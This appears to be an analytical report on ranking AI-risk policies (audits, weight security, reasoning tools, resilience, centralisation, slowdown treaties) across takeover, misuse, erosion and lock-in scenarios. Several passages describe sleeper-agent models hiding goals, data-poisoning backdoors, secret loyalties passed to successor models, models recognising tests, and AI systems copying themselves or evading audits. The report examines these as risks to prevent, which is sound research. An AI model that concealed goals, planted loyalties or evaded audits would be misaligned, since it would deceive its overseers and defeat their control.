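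Security scores zero on erosion because a firm can still hand its decisions over to a perfectly secure model. The lock-in score is the least certain, because security could either reduce or increase that risk. Security against outsiders prevents a foreign government from stealing a model or tampering with it, but it doesn't constrain the people who control access to the model, and Forethought considers senior executives the most significant threat.

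*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests several ways to bind insiders as well:

- Several people have to approve any access to a model without safeguards.
- Different teams control different stages of development, and more than one person reviews all the code.
- Staff take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, store it in several places and check regularly that it still matches.

Security that binds executives has some support in the industry. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy recommends that all companies protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but that nothing in the policy binds Anthropic to do so. Each row should describe one version of a measure, so the analyst could enter ordinary security with a question mark under lock-in, and add a separate row with a plus for security that binds executives.

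Outside testing also makes security harder, because each tester with access gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Funders who pay for deeper outside access should therefore also pay for the testers' security.

### Audits for hidden loyalties and goals

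An alignment audit checks whether a model is concealing objectives. Such an objective could be an accident of training, which matters for takeover, or a loyalty someone added deliberately, which matters for lock-in.

Forethought describes how a planted loyalty could spread. A chief executive replaces engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models build the loyalty into their successors, until a model that has it controls military robots. An early audit could stop the loyalty from spreading, but a late one might rely on AI systems that are themselves part of the plot.

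Behavioural tests cannot rule out a secret loyalty, because a secretly loyal model would behave well until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. Forethought therefore wants auditors to inspect the model's internals, its training data, and ideally the training code and its full change history. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are far easier to spot in the code than in the finished model.

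These audits are one layer in a larger set of defences against coups, which Forethought divides into three groups:

| Group | What it includes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | AI systems follow the law and refuse to plant loyalties; no one person commands enough military AI for a coup; armed forces buy AI from several suppliers | Settle what nobody may use AI to do |
| **Technical enforcement** | Safeguards within models, alignment audits, security against insiders, and exercises in which a team tries to defeat all of these | Make the rules hard to break |
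| **Several centres of power** | Transparency, independent boards, shared access to advanced AI, and limits on merging AI development into a single project | Keep any small group from gaining an overwhelming advantage |

The layers depend on one another. An audit that finds a hidden loyalty achieves little if only the person who planted it receives the results. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the defences on the way to seizing power, though it expects measures that reduce productivity only slightly to be harder to remove.

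Current evidence suggests that planted loyalties would be hard to find. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In February 2026, Anthropic said it expected backdoors planted by tampering with training data to be especially difficult to catch, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The low rating is not evidence that an audit would detect a planted loyalty, because the risk could be low even if audits are weak, since few people are in a position to plant one.

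Alignment audits help least against misuse, and not much more against erosion. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs a model that obeys, so a search for hidden goals would find nothing wrong. In most cases of erosion, AI systems openly do what their owners want. Alignment audits therefore help in only two of the four scenarios, takeover and lock-in. They may still be well worth funding, but the usual praise for "audits" applies mostly to the broader kind in the running example.

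### AI tools that help people reason

AI tools could help voters, journalists, judges and officials check claims, follow complicated events and reach agreements. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes the main case for these tools and tentatively considers them the most cross-cutting way to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

In a podcast interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes three processes that could cause it: a deliberate power grab, the loss of bargaining power once AI can replace human labour, and damage to what she calls epistemics, a society's ability to make sense of events and react appropriately. The processes reinforce one another, because people without economic leverage find it harder to resist a power grab, and people who can't tell what is happening may not notice one. A rule about military robots works only against power grabs,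 while better epistemics would help people notice all three processes and organise against them.

Hadshar expects events to move so fast that nobody will be able to keep up without AI to filter the information, so the choice will be between good tools and bad ones. She is less concerned with the general public than with groups that check power, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, and she wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems.

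Qureshi objects that people would surely distrust what an AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replies that people had reason to distrust the internet but came to believe much of what they read there. If AI systems were blatantly unreliable, people might stop using them, which would avoid some of the worst outcomes. She worries more about systems that are slanted but useful enough that people keep using them.

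This argument is strongest in the two columns where other measures are weakest or hardest to enforce. Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems from large technology companies help choose the candidates and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Such a decline could count as lock-in or erosion, depending on whether a group ends up holding power permanently. Tools that help people see what is going on would be useful in both cases, so the analyst doesn't need to know which is coming.

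Hadshar's case is about concentrated power, so it has to be extended to cover the other columns. In a takeover scenario, better tools could help officials understand a warning from testers in days instead of months, though advice from a misaligned model would be worse than none. The case is weakest for misuse, and that cell gets a question mark. Investigators could use the tools to piece together a plot, but Hadshar points out that a tool for coordination would also help people who want to stage a coup, and it would help terrorists in the same way.

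Hadshar's claim holds up on breadth, since hardly any other measure has a convincing case for a plus under erosion. The size of the effects is much harder to estimate, because the case rests on a plausible mechanism and she considers the field too poorly mapped for firm priorities. The tools also have to arrive before people lose their influence, since understanding the loss afterwards would not let them reverse it. For now, the right entry for effect size is a wide range that includes zero.

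### Resilience to pandemics and cyberattacks

Resilience means limiting the damage from an attack, whoever launches it. Todd describes several layers of defence against an engineered virus. Laboratories regularly sequence all the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything growing exponentially, which works even for a virus nobody has seen before. Essential workers get protective equipment from a stockpile, so power and food supplies keep running. Ultraviolet light and filters clean the air in buildings, and vaccines follow.

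The layers don't have to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and the measures together block 70% of these infections. Each infected person then infects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks.

The most promising approach to cyberattacks is to give defenders a head start. Todd mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model found a security flaw that had survived 27 years of human review, and an attacker could have used the same model to find it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In between, selected partners used them for defence, and Amodei says that many companies secured their systems. This is a company's account of its own decision, and it doesn't show how many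 attacks the delay prevented.

Advocates can reasonably claim that resilience helps in several scenarios. A stockpile of masks protects people from a virus equally well whether a person or a misaligned AI released it. Secure military systems would block one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes, in which plotters hack into robots the armed forces already use. Fewer disasters would also give leaders fewer pretexts for emergency rule. Counting only the signs of its ratings, resilience gets a plus for takeover, misuse and lock-in, and a zero for erosion.

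The sizes tell a different story. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that resilience is equally likely to be adopted and equally effective on every pathway it touches. It touches pathways that carry 80% of the loss from misuse, 10% from takeover, 5% from lock-in and none from erosion. With the running example's weights, the contributions to its expected value are in these proportions:

| Scenario | Weight × coverage | Share of the measure's expected value |
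|---|---|---|
| **Takeover** | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 19% |
| **Misuse** | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 77% |
| **Erosion** | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0% |
| **Lock-in** | 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 4% |

Resilience gets more than three quarters of its benefit from a scenario with a fifth of the weight. For independent audits in the running example, no scenario supplies more than 46% of the benefit. On these figures, resilience is closer to a specialist measure, despite its three pluses.

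The takeover estimate is the most open to challenge. If resilience measures affected pathways that account for 40% of the takeover loss, the takeover column would contribute as much as the misuse column. That share seems too high for pandemics, since AI systems could seize control without making anyone ill. It is more plausible for cyberattacks, because a takeover would probably involve hacking. But the defences would be less certain to work, because copies of a model that already run a company's data centres have legitimate access, and defences that stop criminals may not stop a system that is better than its defenders at finding flaws.

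It therefore makes sense to split the row into pandemic resilience, which is a specialist measure, and cyber resilience, which is somewhat broader. Either could still be an excellent use of money. Todd considers the work on pandemics unusually tractable and much of it still neglected, and both factors would raise its effect in the misuse column. The work could also reduce ordinary colds, but that benefit doesn't belong in a table of AI risk.

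### The table of signs

Outside testing, whistleblower protection, AI reasoning tools, and resilience each have at least three pluses. The first three work by giving people information, so they only help if a board, court or government acts on what it learns. A funder who supports all three spreads money across scenarios but still depends on one kind of response. Resilience complements them because masks and software patches work even if the warnings failed.

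No cell has a minus, but a plus means only that the gains probably outweigh the harm. For example, audits and government oversight can weaken one check on power while strengthening another.

| Measure | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside testing with transparency** | **+** Finds covert abilities and weak monitoring | **+** Finds missing safeguards | **+** Gives some warning of automation, but the effect is small | **+** Shows others who has a dangerous lead |
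| **Whistleblower protection** | **+** Staff can report signs of misalignment that managers ignored | **+** Staff can report that safeguards are off | **0** The drift happens in the open | **+** Staff can expose a plot, as long as humans still do the work |
| **Security of model weights** | **+** Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | **+** Keeps unguarded copies from criminals for a time | **0** Firms can automate with secure models | **?** Keeps outsiders out, but may leave executives in sole control |
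| **Audits for hidden loyalties or goals** | **+** May find goals that arose in training | **0** Most attackers need an obedient model | **0** AI systems openly do what their owners want | **+** May find a planted loyalty before it spreads |
| **AI tools for reasoning** | **+** Help officials to understand warnings in time | **?** Help investigators and attackers alike | **+** Help people to notice the drift and organise | **+** Help courts, legislators and journalists to keep up |
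| **Resilience to pandemics and cyberattacks** | **+** Blocks some means of attack, but AI systems may have others | **+** Limits the damage directly | **0** Nobody needs to attack anything | **+** Protects military systems and removes pretexts, but the effect is small |

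## Measures that help in one scenario and harm in another

That table has no minus signs partly because it came from a search for measures with few opponents. Many of the more ambitious proposals in AI policy help in one scenario and harm in another. This is most common among measures that change who controls AI, since the power to stop a terrorist or a misaligned model is also useful to a dictator.

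### How an average hides harm

Two invented measures have the same expected value under the running example's weights:

| | Takeover (0.40) | Misuse (0.20) | Erosion (0.25) | Lock-in (0.15) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure A** | 10% | 5% | 0% | −20% | 2% |
| **Measure B** | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For A, the sum is 0.40 × 10% + 0.20 × 5% − 0.15 × 20% = 2%. A funder who saw only the last column would not learn that A increases the expected loss from lock-in by a fifth. A's total is also more sensitive to the assumed severity of each scenario. If lock-in were one and a half times as bad as takeover, instead of half as bad, A's expected value would fall to −3.1%, while B's would stay at 2% because B has the same effect in every scenario.

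A measure's overall rating for a single scenario can also hide harm. Lock-in includes coups by company executives and by presidents, so a measure that makes one kind harder and the other easier may show a net effect near zero.

### A single centralised AI project

In a centralised project, a government merges the leading AI companies' work into one programme. Supporters expect this to reduce takeover risk because the companies would stop racing one another and rushing products to market, and their researchers could share safety discoveries that they now keep secret. One programme may also be easier to guard than several companies, which would help against misuse.

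Concentrating AI development in a single project increases the risk of lock-in. Forethought lists exclusive access to powerful AI among the main risk factors for a coup, and considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. A single project brings these people together around one system that nobody outside the project can match.

#### Davidson's reply

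Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, discussed the wider problem with a reader who worried that work against human power grabs might make an AI takeover more likely. Davidson agreed that it might, and that people should be very cautious about measures that trade one risk for the other. But Davidson does not think such a trade is typical, because the possibility of a human power grab itself makes AI takeover more likely:

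- It gives companies and countries more reason to race, since the winner could dominate everyone else.
- A misaligned AI could gain influence by helping ambitious people against their rivals, much as the conquistadors exploited local divisions.
- Plotters would take reckless steps, such as training AI systems to deceive auditors or carrying out an AI adviser's plans without understanding them.

Davidson then went through the main measures one by one:

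| Measure | Human power grab | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment audits** | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk |
| **Security against tampering with model weights** | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk |
| **Obstacles to planting secret loyalties** | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk, because a misaligned AI could less easily pass its goals to its successors |
| **Guardrails and controls on AI systems** | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk |
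| **Clear rules for AI in government and the military** | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk |
| **Transparency about capabilities and computing power** | Probably reduces the risk | Probably reduces the risk |
| **A single centralised project** | Probably increases the risk | Probably reduces the risk |

Davidson is less sure about transparency. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that disclosure would hinder it, but Davidson replies that no company deserves that much trust.

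Davidson concedes that the centralised project is the exception, and concludes that people who worry about human power grabs should hesitate to oppose such projects, while people who worry about AI takeover should hesitate to push for them.

The list is good evidence that most work against coups does not help in one of these two columns and harm in the other, although it records one researcher's quick judgements. The exception, centralisation, is less certain. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under an American national project because it would still be racing other countries. Whether centralisation reduces takeover risk therefore depends on whether it ends the race or only moves it from companies to states.

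Another reply, in a discussion of Forethought's work on coups, accepts that less risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup. The coup would end the race within that country. It would also be evidence that alignment was working, because AI systems strong enough to seize a country would have handed power back to the person instructing them. Only the end of the race belongs in the table, because the table covers causal effects and preventing a coup would not make the AI systems any less obedient. The reply also argues that coups mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over.

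### Government oversight of AI companies

A company in a race has a motive to release a model too early, but an official who can stop it does not share that motive. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the American government be able to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He sees "many huge problems" with the idea but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. On this argument, government oversight helps in both the takeover and misuse scenarios.

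Lifland also thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. These calls create the danger of lock-in, because a government that can stop a model on a judgement call can threaten to do so when a company refuses to help with domestic surveillance.

Hadshar warns that some measures only move power from one group to another. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar says that oversight of AI companies may make a coup by a company less likely but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Even audits for secret loyalties can shift power in this way. A well-meaning company might secretly build its models so that it could deactivate them if a government used them to seize power. If an audit found and removed this mechanism, the company would lose its check on an abusive government.

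The example shows that audits can backfire, but it is a weak reason to oppose them. Outsiders can't tell a benevolent hidden loyalty from a malicious one, and the executives who control a benevolent one may change their minds. A publicly known shutdown mechanism, with keys held by several institutions, could provide the same check without secrecy.

Hadshar's warning about oversight is harder to answer. Suppose companies and governments each account for half of the expected loss from lock-in, and a measure reduces the companies' half by 20% but increases the governments' half by 20%. The lock-in cell is then 0.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 20% = 0%, the same as for a measure that has nothing to do with coups. Qureshi asks whether anyone can reduce the concentration of power or only change who ends up with it. Hadshar does not think the situation is hopeless, because many people still have a little power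 each, and AI tools could help them use it together.

### Open release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for a few companies or governments to monopolise AI, so supporters expect open release to reduce the risk of lock-in. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is uneasy about the campaign against open models for this reason. In a comment reproduced in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he objects to the idea that a good outcome requires "our guys" to dominate the world. Open weights also let independent researchers look for hidden goals in a model without a company's permission, which could help against takeover.

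Open models do the clearest harm in misuse scenarios, because criminals can remove the safeguards. They also have a downside in takeover scenarios, because more groups, including ones that neglect safety, could use them to develop stronger models. In erosion scenarios, open models would make people less dependent on a few suppliers but would also make it cheaper to replace workers, so the net effect is unclear.

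A company that keeps its model's weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. This is a reason to wait when it is unclear whether publishing would do more good than harm across the scenarios. Waiting also gives defenders a head start, which reduces the harm from misuse.

### Surveillance to prevent misuse

A government that read everyone's messages and tracked every purchase of laboratory equipment would catch some terrorists before they released a virus, but it could turn the same system on its opponents. Surveillance of people therefore gets a plus for misuse and a minus for lock-in. It probably gets a minus for erosion too, since people who know they are being watched are less likely to organise against a gradual loss of influence.

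Monitoring AI chips avoids much of this harm. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, against critics who called them Orwellian. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs.

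Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed text to Plan A, separates the direct harm of a regulation from the indirect harm of enforcing it. He guesses that the direct harm would be chip prices rising by a few per cent. As for the indirect harm, the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in a similar way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales.

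The comparison is persuasive for large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. It is less reassuring about enforcement in general, because Alexander's own example of indirect harm is the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. The harm from chip rules is small today but could grow in a similar way if dangerous AI needed less hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once people can train dangerous models on a university department's equipment, both sides could easily hide violations, and that stopping this trend completely might require authoritarian-seeming interventions.

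Chip monitoring also has a smaller benefit. It might reveal someone training a dangerous new model, but it would miss a terrorist who had already downloaded one that runs on a few chips. The ranking should therefore list the two kinds of surveillance in separate rows.

### An internationally enforced slowdown

A slowdown by one country might only let others catch up, so many proposals involve a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the most detailed one, Plan A. (Greenblatt, whose own Plan A for takeover came up earlier, is a co-author.) In the plan's story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from about 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gives four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

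1. Ban the rapid "intelligence explosion" that could follow if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves ever faster.
2. Make companies publish how they train their models.
3. Let many companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.
4. Make progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal would not leave everyone better equipped to race.

The plan's fourth principle leads to "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres without bombing the cheater's territory.

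As Alexander explains, the planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause AI development when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

The plan mainly helps against takeover, by giving researchers more time. Publishing research and spreading AI among many companies should also help against lock-in. The case that the plan helps against erosion is weaker. In the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a government dividend. The plan would make these people rich, but they would lose the bargaining power that comes from work, and their income would depend on politics.

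#### What happens if the deal fails

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but warns that the deal would be fragile. Software progress would pause while the world's computing power kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times (5²) faster than without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 625 times (5⁴) faster. A process that would have taken a year might then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Companies could also immediately use algorithms that had been published but forbidden under the deal.

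The AI Futures Project designed the threat of destruction to prevent this, but Forethought doubts it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect cheating, and by then the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere. The injured side might also decide not to retaliate. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

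Forethought also worries that the plan could lead to lock-in. By 2040 the plan would raise China's share of the world's computing power from 8% before the deal to 20%, and cut America's from 80% to 35%. If the deal then broke down, China would have a better chance of winning, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Forethought still expects the plan to reduce takeover risk by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

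Whether a deal raises or lowers takeover risk depends on how high that risk would be without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a deal has a 70% chance of lasting, with a takeover risk of 5% if it lasts and 70% if it collapses. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 70% = 24.5%. Someone who expects a 60% risk without the deal would conclude that it removes 59% of the risk, while someone who expects 10% would conclude that it increases the risk by 145%.

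Kokotajlo, one of the pessimists, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

#### Who could press the pause button

The writer Ramez Naam objects that the plan would concentrate power. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Naam accepts that the planners want to prevent authoritarianism, but calls their proposals a recipe for it and says they violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Naam also doubts that a sudden leap in AI capability is possible, and so sees the plan as doing real harm to prevent an imaginary disaster.

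Kokotajlo answers the general worry about concentrated power by saying that the plan has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check. Kokotajlo also expects power to concentrate without the plan, with one to three companies dominating the economy if the race continues.

Buterin distinguishes between kinds of pause button. Some let their owners cut off selected people while exempting themselves. Under mutual destruction, any of a few powers could stop advanced computing, but only for everyone, including itself, so the button would be less useful for oppression. Buterin considers this a big improvement, though a few governments could still make an enormous threat.

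A stricter treaty would have similar drawbacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Inspectors would have to monitor any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025. An executive council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also help against misuse and mass unemployment. They admit that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but expect that risk to be lower than on the current course.

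All of this depends on governments agreeing. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the call as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

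#### Shorter delays

Companies can slow down without a treaty, but usually for much less time. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In an estimate published on December 1, Lifland found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. Other research continues during the delay.

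Making companies wait before they use each new model for AI research would achieve more, according to Lifland and to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Policy | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
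| **60-day wait** | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. But in both, even the longer wait would gain months, compared with ten years under Plan A. A row labelled "slowdown" could mean any of these policies, so the analyst has to specify the length. Days gained also don't fully measure the benefit of Anthropic's delay, which was mainly meant to improve the next model's security and alignment. Those improvements could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

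Even a country that slows down alone does not necessarily lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or automated research to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. The harm feared in the lock-in column, that a rival state overtakes and conquers, is therefore smaller than it first appears.

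### Repairing a negative cell

A minus often applies to one version of a measure, not to its goal. For government oversight, the harm comes mainly from giving one agency the power to inspect companies, judge the results and block models in secret. A law could split these powers. Independent inspectors would examine the models, a regulator would decide, a court would hear appeals, and a legislative committee would see the evidence.

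Suppose again that companies and governments each account for half of the loss from lock-in. Oversight by a single agency removes 10% of the companies' half and adds 20% to the governments' half, so its effect is 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 20% = −5%. With several bodies, it removes 8% and adds only 2%, for an effect of +3%. The other figures in this invented table allow for slower decisions:

| Version | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in | Expected value |
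|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agency** | 6% | 4% | 0% | −5% | 2.45% |
| **Several bodies** | 5% | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3.05% |

The redesign lowers the scores for takeover and misuse, but it removes the negative score and raises the total. It works only if the inspectors, the regulator and the judges are independent in practice. If one president appoints them all, the redesign scores the same as the original measure. The redesign also needs its own estimate of the chance of adoption, since governments may prefer the version that gives them more power.

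For the slowdown, Forethought suggests pausing the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less unused hardware to speed up a later race, and countries could still switch to Plan A's approach if this one worked poorly. But secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and developers might have to rely on models whose reasoning people cannot read.

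Some changes that fix a measure in one scenario shift the harm to another. Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval, so that retaliation is certain. That would strengthen the deal, but it would also give control of weapons to the systems the deal is meant to keep in check. After a redesign, an analyst should therefore reassess the measure in every scenario, not only the one that prompted the change.

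### Recording a disputed sign

Some cells stay in dispute after every attempt at repair. When informed people give opposite answers for reasons they can state, a plus-minus sign is more useful than a question mark, together with the assumption that decides between them:

| Measure | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised project** | **±** Does it end the race or move it to states? | **+** | **?** | **−** |
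| **Government oversight by one agency** | **+** | **+** | **0** | **±** Are companies or officials the likelier plotters? |
| **Open release of model weights** | **±** Do outside researchers help more than careless developers harm? | **−** | **?** | **+** |
| **Surveillance of people** | **0** | **+** | **−** | **−** |
| **Plan A** | **±** How high is the risk without a deal? | **+** | **?** | **±** Does the deal last, and who gains if it fails? |

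In a table of percentages, the analyst should calculate the row once for each view instead of averaging the two. If the disputed assumption affects the weights, the analyst should also set them separately for each view.

Suppose a funder could raise the chance of the invented slowdown deal by one percentage point. For the pessimist, who expects a 60% takeover risk without the deal, the effect in the takeover column is 0.01 × 59% = 0.6%. For the optimist, who expects 10%, it is 0.01 × −145% = −1.5%. With the running example's other probabilities and losses unchanged, takeover has a weight of 0.83 for the pessimist and 0.45 for the optimist, so the cell adds 0.5% to the pessimist's expected value and subtracts 0.7% from the optimist's. Before funding work on the deal, the two would do better to discuss how high the takeover risk is without it than to discuss the details of inspection.

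## Combining the estimates into a ranking

The running example compares five measures with the same budget. It uses the weights worked out earlier and the audit row built from adoption, coverage and efficacy. The other effects are invented.

| Measure | Takeover (0.40) | Misuse (0.20) | Erosion (0.25) | Lock-in (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted alignment research** | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
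| **Independent audits** | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| **Biodefence** | 1% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| **Centralised project** | 8% | 6% | −3% | −10% |
| **Reasoning tools** | 1% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Targeted alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Biodefence means protection against engineered pandemics.

One measure "dominates" another if it does at least as well in every column and better in one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options, and that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. None of the five measures here is dominated, and the five rules from decision theory applied below produce three different winners.

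### Expected value

An intervention's expected value is the sum of weight × effect over the four scenarios. For audits, this is 0.40 × 4% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% = 3.5%. Alignment research ranks first at 0.40 × 10% = 4.0%, all of it from one scenario. Reasoning tools get 2.85%, biodefence 2.8% and the centralised project 2.15%.

Ranking by expected value assumes that the weights are accurate enough to trade a gain in one scenario against a loss in another. For example, the centralised project adds 10% to the loss from lock-in, but this lowers its total by only 1.5 percentage points because lock-in has a weight of 0.15. Expected value suits a funder who has some evidence for the weights and makes many grants, so that no single failure matters much.

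Analysts who distrust their weights sometimes give every scenario the same one. With weights of 0.25 each, audits rank first at 3.5%, biodefence and reasoning tools tie at 3.25%, and alignment research falls to 2.5%. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* that equal weights make sense only if there is no reason to think one possibility more likely than another. Equal weighting also makes the results depend on how the analyst divides the scenarios. Splitting misuse into biological attacks and cyberattacks, for example, would raise its total weight from 25% to 40%.

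### The best worst case

worst-case score = smallest effect in the measure's row

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the measure with the highest worst-case score. Audits rank first at 2%, followed by reasoning tools at 1%. Alignment research and biodefence both score 0%, and the centralised project scores −10%.

This rule needs no weights and suits people for whom failure in any scenario would be unacceptable. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) contrast a city that might run out of water, where planners have good reason to concentrate on extreme scenarios, with a stream restoration project, where a poor result would be less serious.

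The worst-case rule's main defect is that it ignores probability. Suppose new evidence raised takeover's weight to 0.97 and left 0.01 for each of the other scenarios. Alignment research would then remove 9.7% of the total expected loss and audits only about 4.0%. The rule would still pick audits, because alignment research does nothing in the other three scenarios, even though they now carry little weight. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that the rule amounts to extreme risk aversion, since the worst scenario determines the choice as long as it is possible, however unlikely.

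They also warn that a tiny difference can decide the ranking if one scenario goes badly whatever anyone does. The "other" column, which the example leaves out, could easily have this effect. If audits removed 0.1% of the loss there and reasoning tools removed 0.2%, that difference of 0.1 percentage points would put reasoning tools first overall.

### The smallest maximum regret

regret = best effect in the column − the measure's own effect

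maximum regret = largest regret in the measure's row

Regret is what a funder would have missed by choosing this measure instead of the best one for the scenario that occurred. The best effects in the four columns are 10%, 12%, 6% and 5%, so the regrets, in percentage points, are:

| Measure | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted alignment research** | 0 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
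| **Independent audits** | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| **Biodefence** | 9 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| **Centralised project** | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| **Reasoning tools** | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Audits have the smallest maximum regret, 8, and win, although they are not the best measure in any scenario.

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) explains that the worst-case rule guards against bad scenarios, while the regret rule also guards against missing a large gain in a favourable one. A scenario in which every measure does equally badly does not affect regret, because no other choice would have done better. Anderson and Zachary tested both rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options. The regret rule did modestly better, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

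Regret suits decision-makers who will have to defend their choice afterwards. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected politicians for this reason. After an engineered pandemic, for example, a minister who had spent the whole budget on alignment research would have to explain why there were no masks. The rule also appeals to public bodies because its procedure is clear and uses no contestable probabilities, which makes them harder to accuse of favouritism. Britain's electricity system operator has used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity to secure.

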